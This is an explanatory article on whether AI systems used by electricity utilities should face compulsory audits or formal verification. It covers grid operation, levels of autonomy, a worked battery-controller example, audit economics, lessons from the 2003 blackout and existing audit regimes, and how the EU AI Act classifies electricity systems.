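# Compulsory audit and formal verification of AI in electricity utilities

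## AI in electricity utilities and what it means to audit it

An electricity utility generates electricity, carries it over wires or sells it to customers, and many do all three. For decades, utilities have used computers to help run their networks. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, look for damage in photographs of power lines, predict outages and, in a few cases, control equipment. An audit of such a system is a structured examination of it and its operator against stated criteria, with recorded findings. Whether the law should require these audits, and how deep they should go, depends on what the AI does and how its errors affect the grid.

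### How a grid is run

Power stations, wind farms and solar farms generate electricity. Transformers raise its voltage so that the transmission network loses less energy carrying it long distances across a region. Near towns, other transformers lower the voltage, and the distribution network carries the power to customers. The American system has roughly 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire, according to a July 2026 speech by Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the trade magazine POWER reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

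Grids store little energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When consumption exceeds generation, the rotating machines slow down and the frequency drops below its standard value, 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Staff in a control room watch measurements from across the network, instruct generators and open or close switches. In parts of the United States, one system operator does this for many utilities. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90% of the state's load with about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

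Every line has a limit on how much power it can carry, usually because of heat. Current warms the conductor, which lengthens and sags, and a sagging line can touch a tree. Operators cannot simply send the power another way, because electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. To relieve a heavily loaded line, they have to switch parts of the network or change how much power generators, batteries or customers supply or use at either end of the line.

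Protection relays back up the operators. A relay measures current and voltage, and if it detects signs of a fault, it makes a circuit breaker disconnect the line, often within a fraction of a second. This protects the equipment, but the power the line was carrying shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If they overload in turn, the disconnections can cascade. In August 2003, lines in Ohio sagged into trees while the control room's alarm software was down without anyone noticing, and the cascade cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

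The main defence is a planning rule called N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. Two parallel lines rated at 300 MW each should therefore carry only about 300 MW in total, so that either can take the full load if the other fails. Checking the rule means calculating the flows after each possible loss, and repeating the calculation as conditions change. ERCOT says this calculation is slow enough to limit how many cases it can study in real time, and it lists faster calculation among the possible future benefits of machine learning.

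### What AI does there now

American federal law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This covers both programs that forecast demand and programs that operate switches. For an auditor, it is more useful to classify systems by how far they act without a person. The table gives five levels of autonomy, using the example of a battery that relieves a heavily loaded power line.

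| Autonomy level | What the system does | With the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informs | Shows operators a forecast of the flow on the line |
| 1 | Recommends | Suggests a battery setting, which an operator enters by hand |
| 2 | Acts after approval | Prepares the setting and sends it once an operator confirms |
| 3 | Acts unless stopped | Sends the setting after a short delay unless an operator cancels |
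| 4 | Acts alone within set limits | Sends the setting with no person involved |

Most AI uses in utilities are at level 0, and the oldest of these is forecasting. Researchers were already trying neural networks for forecasting in 1990 (Chen, Fan et al., *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, 2024). A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers set by training on data rather than by a programmer. ERCOT runs two newer forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers who can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. They average the results of seven machine-learning models and add a neural network for some extreme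 weather.

For *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, Dziho (2026) built two small models of this kind as teaching examples. One predicted ERCOT's hourly load without weather data and was off by 480 MW on average, against peaks of 70,000 to 85,000 MW. The other sorted points on a test network into those with normal voltage and those at risk. It was 84% accurate but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk.

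Inspection is the other common use. Dziho cites Baltimore Gas and Electric, which flies drones along transmission lines and uses image-recognition software to label what they photograph, and National Grid, which uses satellites to track tree growth near its equipment. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data for the same purpose, and Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in inspections and customer service, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. A level 0 system can still do harm. For example, Pacific Gas and Electric has demonstrated dynamic line rating, which recalculates a line's limit from present conditions. Operators who trusted a rating that was too high would overload the line themselves.

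Much of the new activity is at Level 1, though a good part of it is pilots and announcements. California's system operator is piloting an assistant that reads written outage reports, matches them with grid data and summarises the important points, so it falls between informing and recommending. In May 2026 Air Space Intelligence (2026), a software company, announced that it would supply National Grid with a system that compares millions of planning scenarios and recommends actions, but the press release gives no results. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are to test control-room AI in the laboratory's own operations centre, not on a live grid. An executive at Utilidata, which sells software for distribution networks, told Utility Dive in 2025 that algorithms were already producing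 usable suggestions but that utilities lacked the equipment and communications to act on them.

Clear named cases at levels 2 and 3 are hard to find, partly because public descriptions rarely include the detail needed to determine the level. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Idaho National Laboratory, describes fire-detection models in California that can trigger the shutdown of a power line. This is level 2 if an operator has to approve the shutdown and level 4 if nobody does, and the auditor's work would be very different in each case.

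The evidence at level 4 is thin. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous control. Their main example of a working closed loop, in which software measures, decides and acts with no person in between, is Entergy Louisiana. Its system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, but that figure comes from the trade press. The account also combines two functions, and it is not clear that AI closes the loop in either. One is a model that predicts from smart-meter data which transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them. The other is automatic rerouting of power around faults, which utilities were doing with ordinary programmed logic long before machine learning.

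Firmer examples come from smaller equipment near the customer. A study by the University of Michigan and Utilidata found that a chip inside smart meters, reading the local network 32,000 times a second, could help utilities quickly steady the voltage swings that car charging causes. The study was a demonstration, and Utilidata is the vendor. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* discusses AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and AI that moves household consumption to cheaper hours. Both are starting to be used and both act by themselves, but neither operates a transmission line.

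In October 2026, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, named demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as current uses, and reported that uneven outputs, or outputs that nobody can audit, were holding back wider use. One expert in the article thought that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. POWER cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, without saying who ran it, in which 96% called AI a strategic focus while 42% were still exploring it or at an early stage. ERCOT attributes its own slow pace partly to models that staff cannot interpret, incomplete and scattered data, and cybersecurity rules that make cloud computing awkward.

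All of this depends on what companies choose to disclose. Better information may come from New York, where regulators voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

### What an audit is

Utility Dive's headline on the New York story said that the state "audits" utility AI. The regulators actually ordered an inventory of every use, together with the utilities' policies, and said they would judge those policies against accepted frameworks for governing AI. That covers only paperwork, whereas a full audit also examines the system itself and how people run it: what data it receives, how it behaves on difficult inputs, who sees its alarms, and whether anybody can switch it off.

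"Formal" has two meanings in this field, and buyers can easily confuse them. A formal audit is an official procedure with written criteria, evidence and a signed report, and it need not involve mathematics. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range. For instance, a vendor could prove that its network never orders the battery to charge when the demand reading is above 100 MW. The proof would cover untested readings because it puts bounds on the network's arithmetic over the whole range at once. It would not show that the demand meter was accurate, or that the utility had installed the version of the network that the vendor analysed. An audit should check both, and can use the proof as part of its evidence.

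Audits also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when a utility's own engineers go through the battery's logs. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier. For example, the utility might send people to the company that trained the network to look at the training data and test records. In a third-party audit, an independent body with no stake in the result examines the organisation.

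Second-party audits are important because utilities buy much of their AI from outside suppliers, but they favour large utilities. Stewart and colleagues observe that large utilities can try several tools on their own test equipment, while small ones tend to buy finished products and often lack the bargaining power to have them changed. A right to inspect the supplier's records is of little use to a rural cooperative if the supplier can easily do without its business.

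### The running example

Suppose a line rated at 100 MW supplies a district, with a 20 MW battery at the district's end. The battery can discharge at up to 20 MW, which relieves the line, or charge at up to 20 MW, which adds to its load. A neural network uses the demand, the weather and the battery's charge to send a new setting every five minutes, or 105,120 settings a year. No person approves them, so the system is at level 4.

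Write *D* for the district's demand in megawatts and *B* for the battery's output, negative when it charges. Ignoring losses, the flow on the line is

*F* = *D* − *B*,

and the network has to keep *F* at or below 100. When demand is below 80 MW no setting can break the limit, since even charging at full power adds only 20. Above 120 MW no setting can save it. Between those figures everything depends on the network, and the worst it can do is to charge at full power when demand is 120 MW, which puts 140 MW on the line.

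If one in 10,000 of the network's settings were bad, it would send about ten bad settings a year. Most would probably do no harm, because demand would be low. But errors may not occur at random. A network trained on data with few heatwaves is most likely to fail during one, when demand is high and the line is already hot.

On such an evening, demand might reach 112 MW, and the battery should then discharge at 12 MW or more. If the network instead orders it to charge at 10 MW, and no separate device checks the order, the line carries 122 MW and an alarm appears in the control room. The relays probably do not act at once, because engineers usually set them to tolerate a moderate overload while operators respond. An operator who understands the alarm can override the battery. Otherwise, the network's next order, five minutes later, may correct the error if it was a fluke, but if a faulty meter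 or a gap in the training data caused it, the network will very likely repeat it.

Meanwhile the conductor heats and sags. Either an overload relay eventually trips the line, or the line touches a tree and a relay trips it almost instantly. The district's supply then shifts to the other lines that serve it. If the utility has followed the N-1 rule, those lines carry the load and no customer notices. But the grid was only sure to survive one loss, so another fault that evening could black out the district. If the other lines cannot carry the load, they trip too and the district loses power immediately.

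The same result can also come about more slowly. The network might drain the battery during the afternoon, keeping every setting within the line's limit, and leave nothing to discharge when demand peaks. An auditor who checked the settings one at a time would miss this.

The N-1 rule also works best when failures are independent. A supplier may sell the same neural network to the owners of fifty batteries, and all fifty could make the same error on a hot evening. Stewart and colleagues include synchronised responses that upset voltage or frequency in their list of AI's operational risks. A reserve sized for the loss of one element may not cover them.

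## Deciding whether audits should be compulsory

Utilities can commission audits of their AI voluntarily, so a legislator or regulator has reason to require them only if utilities would otherwise audit too little and the requirement would make the grid safer, not just add paperwork.

Suppose an error by the battery network blacks out the district, leaving 100 MW of demand unserved for four hours, or 400 MWh in total. If each megawatt-hour not supplied costs customers $10,000, they lose $4 million. The utility itself might lose $200,000 in sales and repairs. If the chance of this is 5% a year and an audit costing $50,000 a year would halve it, the audit would save an average of $105,000 a year. Only $5,000 of that would go to the utility, so it has no financial reason to pay for the audit.

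In symbols, let *p* be the yearly chance of failure, *r* the share of failures that an audit would prevent, *C* the audit's yearly cost, *L* the total loss from a failure and *U* the utility's part of that loss. An order to audit does some good when

*p r U* < *C* < *p r L*.

If *C* is below *p r U*, the utility should want the audit even if it isn't compulsory. If *C* is above *p r L*, the audit is a waste, as it would be in the example if the chance of failure were 1% a year instead of 5%. These figures are only illustrative. For most real systems, nobody knows *p* or *r* with any confidence. Most of the arguments below are about one of these five quantities.

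### What the 2003 blackout showed

North America has already faced this choice over grid reliability in general. Until the blackout of August 2003, voluntary guidelines governed how companies ran the interconnected grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) investigated the blackout and told the two countries' leaders that it had been preventable and that compliance with reliability rules must become mandatory, with substantial penalties. Mandatory compliance was the first of its 46 recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Congress provided for enforceable standards in 2005.

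The alarm software that failed that day ran at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility at the centre of the blackout. It normally gave operators visible and audible signals of events on the network. IT World Canada reported that the investigators' interim report concluded that a software failure at the company "may have contributed significantly" to the outage. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) described a bug in a system compiled from four million lines of code. The program was at level 0, meaning that it only informed operators, so a regulator cannot safely exempt a tool on that ground alone.

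The investigators looked beyond the software. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that now writes the compulsory standards, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) identifies the causes as the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations involved. The task force faulted FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees, and found that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. An auditor who read only the code might well have missed one bug in four million lines. Asking how operators would find out that their alarms had stopped would have been easier.

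FirstEnergy's program was ordinary code, so its failure is weak evidence of how often neural networks fail. Anyone who argues that AI needs no audits because it has a clean record on the grid should state how many system-years that record covers. Suppose ten level 4 systems had each run for two years without a serious failure. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of failure-free trials to get an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Here that is 3/20, so the true rate could still be as high as 15% per system per year, three times the rate that justified the audit in the example above. Such a record would rule out a failure every few months, but not a rare failure on a very hot evening.

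Even that limit assumes that the systems fail independently and that utilities disclose their failures. State officials told WXXI News that New York's order for twice-yearly reports is one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. Most regulators have therefore probably had no systematic way to count failures.

### Why utilities might audit too little

The economic argument for compulsory audits is that customers bear most of the losses from a blackout. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a paper on protecting critical infrastructure, calls such dangers public risks. They fall on many people, often long after the decisions that created them, and the companies responsible tend to ignore them. Kolt (2024) makes the same point about AI developers, who compete to build the most capable systems and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm those systems cause.

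There is weak evidence that electricity companies think this way. LSE's *Private companies operating critical infrastructure are not taking cybersecurity threats seriously enough* (2024) observes that cyber-crime is nowhere near the top of the risks that American electricity companies list in their annual filings to investors. The article acknowledges that companies may use those filings for financial risks, and that insurance may have reduced what they stand to lose. Utilities may also be less indifferent than this suggests, because regulators can fine them and refuse to let them recover costs from customers, and a large blackout can end careers. All of this raises *U*. These pressures are strongest after a spectacular failure and much weaker for a small yearly risk that has not yet materialised.

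A second problem is that buyers cannot see inside much of what they buy, and small utilities have little power to demand access. A defender of voluntary arrangements can answer that buyers often do not need access. The owner of the battery could test the network's outputs without knowing how it computes them. The owner could also fit a simple safety device, separate from the AI, that blocks any order to charge when the line is close to 100 MW. The contents of the model would then matter much less, though they would still matter somewhat because the device would not stop the network from draining the battery too early.

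An order to audit solves the access problem only if it binds the vendor. New York City's Local Law 144, which has required yearly bias audits of certain hiring and promotion software since July 2023, puts the duty on employers, most of whom lease the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that neither the employer nor the auditor it hires typically has direct access to the developer's system and training data. A law that placed the whole duty on utilities would leave the same gap in access.

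A fault at one vendor can affect many customers at once. If a faulty update switched fifty 20 MW batteries, 1,000 MW in total, from full discharge to full charge, demand on the grid would rise by 2,000 MW. Each owner has little reason to think about the other 49 batteries, and rules applied to one site at a time can also miss the combined risk. GAO, the federal audit office, found a comparable gap in cybersecurity. It reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had no assurance that its threshold for compulsory compliance suited the risk of an attack spread over many places.

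However, compulsory audits might worsen the concentration of utilities on the same few products. If certification is expensive, fewer vendors will offer certified products and more utilities will run the same ones. Auditors who all follow one method may also miss the same fault everywhere. A register of which utility runs which version of which model would show this concentration and cost much less.

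The last argument is that voluntary audits would miss careless utilities, because only careful ones would commission them. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* contends that decades of relying on voluntary partnership with industry have left key American systems vulnerable. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, go further and question whether the industry should still regulate its own reliability through NERC. They argue that self-regulation worked when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the business, but that the conditions that once justified it, including an alignment of public and private interests, no longer hold.

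But some utilities that skip audits are small rather than careless, and a legal duty to audit would not give them money or expertise. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had worked with the compulsory cybersecurity standards for the American grid. Seven of them said that smaller utilities struggled more because they lacked money and expertise.

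### What compulsion would cost

Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, makes the most direct argument from cost. It was responding to a consultation on the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties in advance on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Eurelectric warned that the documentation and logging requirements could make some models uneconomic, and that companies might have to shut down useful algorithms for lack of resources. It wanted the strict rules to apply only to AI that directly affects safety components, and not to supporting tools. Eurelectric is an interested party, but its prediction is plausible for a forecasting tool that saves a modest amount of money.

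The best-known cost estimates predate the final law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the European Commission's estimate that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, including the cost of verifying compliance. An earlier study ordered by the Commission put the figure at up to 17%. Both are forecasts for high-risk AI in general rather than for electricity. At those rates, a vendor that spent $2 million developing the battery network would pay an extra $120,000 to $340,000. That is a large expense for one 20 MW battery. Spread over fifty buyers, even the highest figure comes to $6,800 each, although every site would also need its own check of meters, settings and staff. The cost to each utility therefore depends heavily on whether the law lets utilities share one examination of a common model.

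If a tool would have prevented outages, delaying it for an audit can cost more than the audit itself. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures and holds back cleaner technology, such as software to cut carbon emissions from coal-fired power stations. A contributor to the trade forum Energy Central complains that, because of cybersecurity standards, American utilities with the more important grid systems hardly use cloud computing for operations, even when they want to. Someone who had helped to draft those standards told Sahin and colleagues that if the full rules applied to the small generators that restart a grid after a blackout, the cost could drive them out of business and leave the grid less reliable.

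These examples count against rigid or outdated rules more than against audits themselves. On this account, IEC 61508 holds AI back because it offers AI hardly any way to qualify. A workable audit could provide one, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* considers whether the Act might make the older standard less of an obstacle. Utilities also have reason to want such an audit, since Wilden reported that outputs nobody could audit were among the obstacles to wider use. The objection to compulsory audits is strongest where they would delay a tool that the utility could otherwise use safely at once, as with most demand forecasts.

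### Whether rules on outcomes are enough

Another objection is that the law does not need to regulate how a utility makes its decisions. It can require the utility to keep line flows within their limits and maintain supply, and penalise it for failing, whether a neural network, a spreadsheet or an operator caused the failure. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has taken a position close to this. Pinsent Masons' *AI will transform the energy industry in time* reports that Ofgem considered existing law sufficient for AI in the energy system when it drafted its guidance, and would keep the question under review.

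The view has merit because an outcome rule raises *U* towards *L* in the calculation above, and a utility that expects to pay for the whole loss will buy any audit worth having. The rule also leaves engineers free to choose a better safeguard than an audit. For the battery, the outcome is easy to measure, because the regulator only has to check whether the flow on the line exceeded 100 MW. If the network makes ten bad settings a year and some overload the line, the regulator will see the overloads in the records.

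Rules on outcomes work less well for rare and catastrophic failures. A network that fails only in an exceptional heatwave has a perfect record until it causes a blackout, and no penalty afterwards restores what customers lost. *Cybersecurity Regulation* raises the same difficulty for digital security, where a rule cannot really be performance-based if nobody can measure performance. Blame is also hard to assign. Kaminski notes in *The Developing Law of AI* that harms from AI tend to be systemic and large in scale, and that people who sue have trouble proving what caused the harm. She counts these as arguments for regulating in advance, but warns that this kind of regulation has known problems of its own.

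European law shows that the financial threat to vendors can be incomplete. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the Act imposes duties in advance but contains no rules on liability afterwards. The EU's separate law on defective products now covers software, but if a malfunctioning AI system damages the electricity network, the owner may have to rely on national liability laws, which differ between countries. Vendors in some countries may therefore pay much less of the cost than vendors in others, and none is certain to pay all of it.

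Outcome rules are therefore a good foundation for regulating tools whose errors are frequent, small and visible. The argument for adding an audit applies to errors that are rare, large or hard to trace, and even then its strength depends on *r*, the share of failures that audits prevent.

### How well compulsory audits have worked

Two existing regimes give some idea of *r*, though neither was designed for AI in utilities. One is the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, cybersecurity rules for the North American grid that NERC writes, FERC approves and regional bodies enforce. They became compulsory in 2008. The other is Local Law 144.

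Research on CIP has mostly relied on asking the people involved. A Stanford University project set out to interview and survey technical experts, compliance officers and regulators. Its web page, CISAC's *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, said at the outset that there was no consensus on whether the standards worked. Some people credited them with raising awareness and budgets, while others called them an expensive box-ticking exercise. In *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, Clark-Ginsberg (2019) reported that his work with Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University found that the standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks but not all, and at times may have made them worse.

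In interviews by Sahin and colleagues, 16 of the 22 participants said that detailed security standards could leave utilities with unsafe practices if the standards were not updated often enough. One, a former auditor, gave the example of password rules, which prescribe length and a mix of characters. Security specialists now prefer long, simple passphrases, which he said the standards do not allow. Another participant said a new standard can take two to four years to come into force. Rules for auditing neural networks would become outdated faster than rules for passwords.

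All 22 nevertheless agreed that the standards give the industry a baseline of security. Their complaints were about the audits. Sixteen said some utilities had to pull staff away from operations and maintenance to collect evidence, and ten thought the effort of preparing for an audit outweighed its value to security. One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Nine described rehearsals in which staff practised answering the auditor's questions. Fourteen complained that the standards allow no deviation, so a utility that installs 99.9% of its software updates on time is still in violation.

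The views of these 22 participants cannot be taken as those of the whole industry. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and personal contacts, and asked mainly about difficulties. Nineteen had worked on implementing the standards, and so can be expected to dislike the paperwork, while only eight had audited anyone. Yet the group did not want to abolish enforcement. Seventeen called financial penalties essential, and twelve thought the existing ones too weak to deter every organisation. Fourteen favoured auditing good performers less often, which would reduce the burden while keeping audits compulsory.

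The complaint about auditors is harder to dismiss. Sixteen participants had met auditors with a background in office computing who did not understand the equipment that runs a grid, and utilities spent audit time teaching them. Such auditors would also have to learn about AI. The assurance company DNV assembled eight experts in AI, the industrial process, law and assurance to assess its own system for monitoring medium-voltage cables against the AI Act, according to DNV's *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application*. DNV sells such assessments, so it has some interest in making them look demanding. Still, if an assessment typically needs even four experts, there would be too few competent people to carry out a law that ordered audits of every forecasting tool at once. A legal duty creates a market for audits, which in time produces more auditors, as happened in accounting.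 That is a reason to begin with few systems and expand later.

CIP is strict, and the organizations it regulates find it burdensome. New York City's Local Law 144 has had the opposite problem, with few employers publishing the documents it requires. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

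The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which applies only if the software replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test, so outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that the law does not cover. The researchers call this null compliance. A utility with the same freedom could avoid an audit by having an operator click "confirm" on every battery setting and claiming that the AI only advises.

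The employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for not complying, while a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost far more. Utilities would face a similar choice if an audit report could serve as evidence against them after a blackout.

The audits that did appear were often poor. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits up to November 2024. They collected 116, and found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the usual rule of thumb in American employment cases. Most audits reported ratios of at least 0.8. But many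 applicants had not stated their sex or race, and the researchers showed that including them could often have brought a tool's ratio below 0.8. In the example, if the software had also rejected 20 women whose sex was not recorded, the women's true rate would be 40 in 120 and the ratio would be 0.67.

An audit may create false confidence if people believe it proves more than it does. Early press coverage said the law made companies prove their software was free of bias, which the audits could not do. An audit of the battery network could mislead in the same way if it used only the days with complete meter data, because it would leave out the hot days when meters failed.

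The city did not catch the problems either. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the details. City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The officials had not consulted the city's technology office. That department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

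The two regimes suggest that organisations carry out compulsory audits when the regulator defines who is covered, sends inspectors and imposes fines, and that very few do when it does none of these. It is much less certain whether the audits prevent harm. The CIP research relies on participants' beliefs, and *Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Comparing cyber incidents at sites just above and just below the threshold for the strictest CIP duties would provide better evidence than either.

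### Four forms a legal duty could take

A legislator can accept part of the case for compulsion without accepting all of it. The table compares four forms of duty, applied to the battery network.

| Option | What the utility must do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Tell the regulator what the network controls, who supplied it and which version is running | Whether the network is safe |
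| Self-assessment | Have its own engineers check the network against official criteria and sign the result | Whether they were competent and candid |
| Independent audit | Let an outside body examine the network, its records and the people who run it | Whether the criteria were sound, and what changed after the visit |
| Approval before use | Keep the network disconnected until an outside body accepts the evidence | How long a useful tool must wait, and how it behaves later |

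Reporting costs little enough to justify even for low-risk tools, and the other options depend on it, since a regulator cannot choose systems to audit without a list of them. New York's Public Service Commission has started with reporting and plans to use what it learns to decide what further rules it needs. The weakness is that utilities write the list themselves. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, which came up in a state audit of the city's AI governance, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city answered that its latest report documented a record number of tools, but agencies that report more tools may still be leaving some out. A regulator would therefore need to check the lists from a sample of utilities against their purchasing records.

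Self-assessment costs more, but a utility can learn a good deal about its own systems from it. Oliva (2023), in *Readiness Assessment for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, used the draft Act to build a checklist for AI in critical infrastructure, and information security experts gave it an average of 92.9% on a standard usability scale. That score does not show whether two engineers would reach the same answer with the checklist or would catch a dangerous network. The rules may also be unclear. Pisz-Weglarz (2025), in *Evaluation of the impact of the AI act on transmission system operators*, finds that the Act leaves ambiguities about compliance even for the large companies that run transmission networks. Self-assessment suits tools whose mistakes an operator would notice and correct in ordinary work. It is a poor choice for the battery network, where the engineers would be assessing their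 own work and nobody reviews the settings before they take effect.

An independent audit is worth its cost there, provided the law avoids the faults of Local Law 144. The regulator, not the utility, should decide which systems the audit covers, and the vendor must open its records to the auditor. The criteria also need a pass mark, such as the 100 MW limit. Local Law 144 has none, so employers must publish their ratios but can keep using the software whatever the ratios are. Without those conditions, a legislator would do better to require only reporting, which at least does not encourage anyone to believe that a system is safe.

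Approval before use is the only option that guarantees an examination before the first heatwave. The arguments about delay also apply most strongly to this option, particularly if every retrained version of a neural network needs new approval. For a single 20 MW battery with an independent safety limit, approval is probably too much. It makes more sense for a model a vendor intends to sell to fifty owners, whose combined error could exceed the grid's reserves. One approval could cover the shared model, and a shorter audit at each site could check the meters, the settings and the safety limit.

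## Which systems the law covers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act regulates artificial intelligence in general, including its use in electricity. It imposes extensive duties on systems it classes as high-risk and few or none on most others, so a utility first needs to know which class its system falls into. In July 2026, before the high-risk duties had begun to apply, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition that decides most electricity cases and postponed the duties to December 2027.

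The test has three steps: whether the software is an AI system, whether it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, and whether the company using it is a critical entity.

### From software to safety component

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The battery network qualifies because it learned through training, rather than from a programmer's rules, how to turn demand and weather into a setting. Systems that forecast demand also qualify. The Florence School of Regulation points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition use estimating energy consumption from smart meters and weather data as an example.

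The Act generally does not cover programs that only follow rules written by programmers. It would therefore probably exclude the alarm software that failed in Ohio in 2003, however dangerous that failure was, and switching that reroutes power by fixed logic.

An AI system can be high-risk under two provisions. Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as lifts and gas appliances, where other EU laws already require an outside assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. The controller of a grid battery would normally fall under Annex III.

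Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its provider, usually the vendor, intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to property or to people's health and safety. It is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers either, whatever the provider intended.

Two new paragraphs in Article 6 can conflict. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, and it prevails where both apply because it operates "notwithstanding paragraph 1a". A vendor therefore cannot exempt the battery network from the Act merely by calling it an optimiser.

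The wording is less clear about property. The definition mentions danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. An optimiser's worst failure might be to burn out a transformer in a locked substation with nobody nearby. That optimiser would be a safety component under the definition, but paragraph 1a arguably excludes it, and paragraph 1b does not clearly reverse that exclusion. A court could still count it as a safety component by deciding that a system able to destroy a transformer cannot be "non-safety related".

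The new definition took effect on 27 July 2026 because it is in a chapter of the Act that already applied. Paragraphs 1a and 1b are in the chapter on high-risk systems, and for electricity they apply from 2 December 2027, the same day as the duties.

The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire detector in a substation fits this description because the grid can run without it, but software that the grid needs to run does not, even though its failure could be much worse. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do, and paragraph 1b contains no exception for such software.

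The third step is to check who uses the system. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat an infrastructure system as high-risk only if the company using it has been designated as a provider of essential services. National governments make these designations under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. In electricity, according to the Florence School, governments can designate suppliers, network operators, producers and market participants, and the essential services include energy storage.

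The same network could therefore be high-risk at one battery and not at the next. A utility can ask for a compliant system in its purchasing documents without telling the vendor whether it is a critical entity. Authorities also assess companies individually when designating critical entities. If fifty undesignated owners ran the same network, none of their systems would be high-risk on the Commission's reading, even though one faulty update could affect them all.

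### The Commission's electricity examples

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them. The table lists the main electricity examples from *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission web page that accompanies the draft.

| System | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
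|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls guarding a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection supporting decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
| Anomaly detection whose findings an operator checks | No | It only enriches the operator's decision |
| Outage warnings to a control centre | No | They are one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
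| Demand forecasts | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, for example over 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link between the system and harm |
| Cybersecurity monitoring | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

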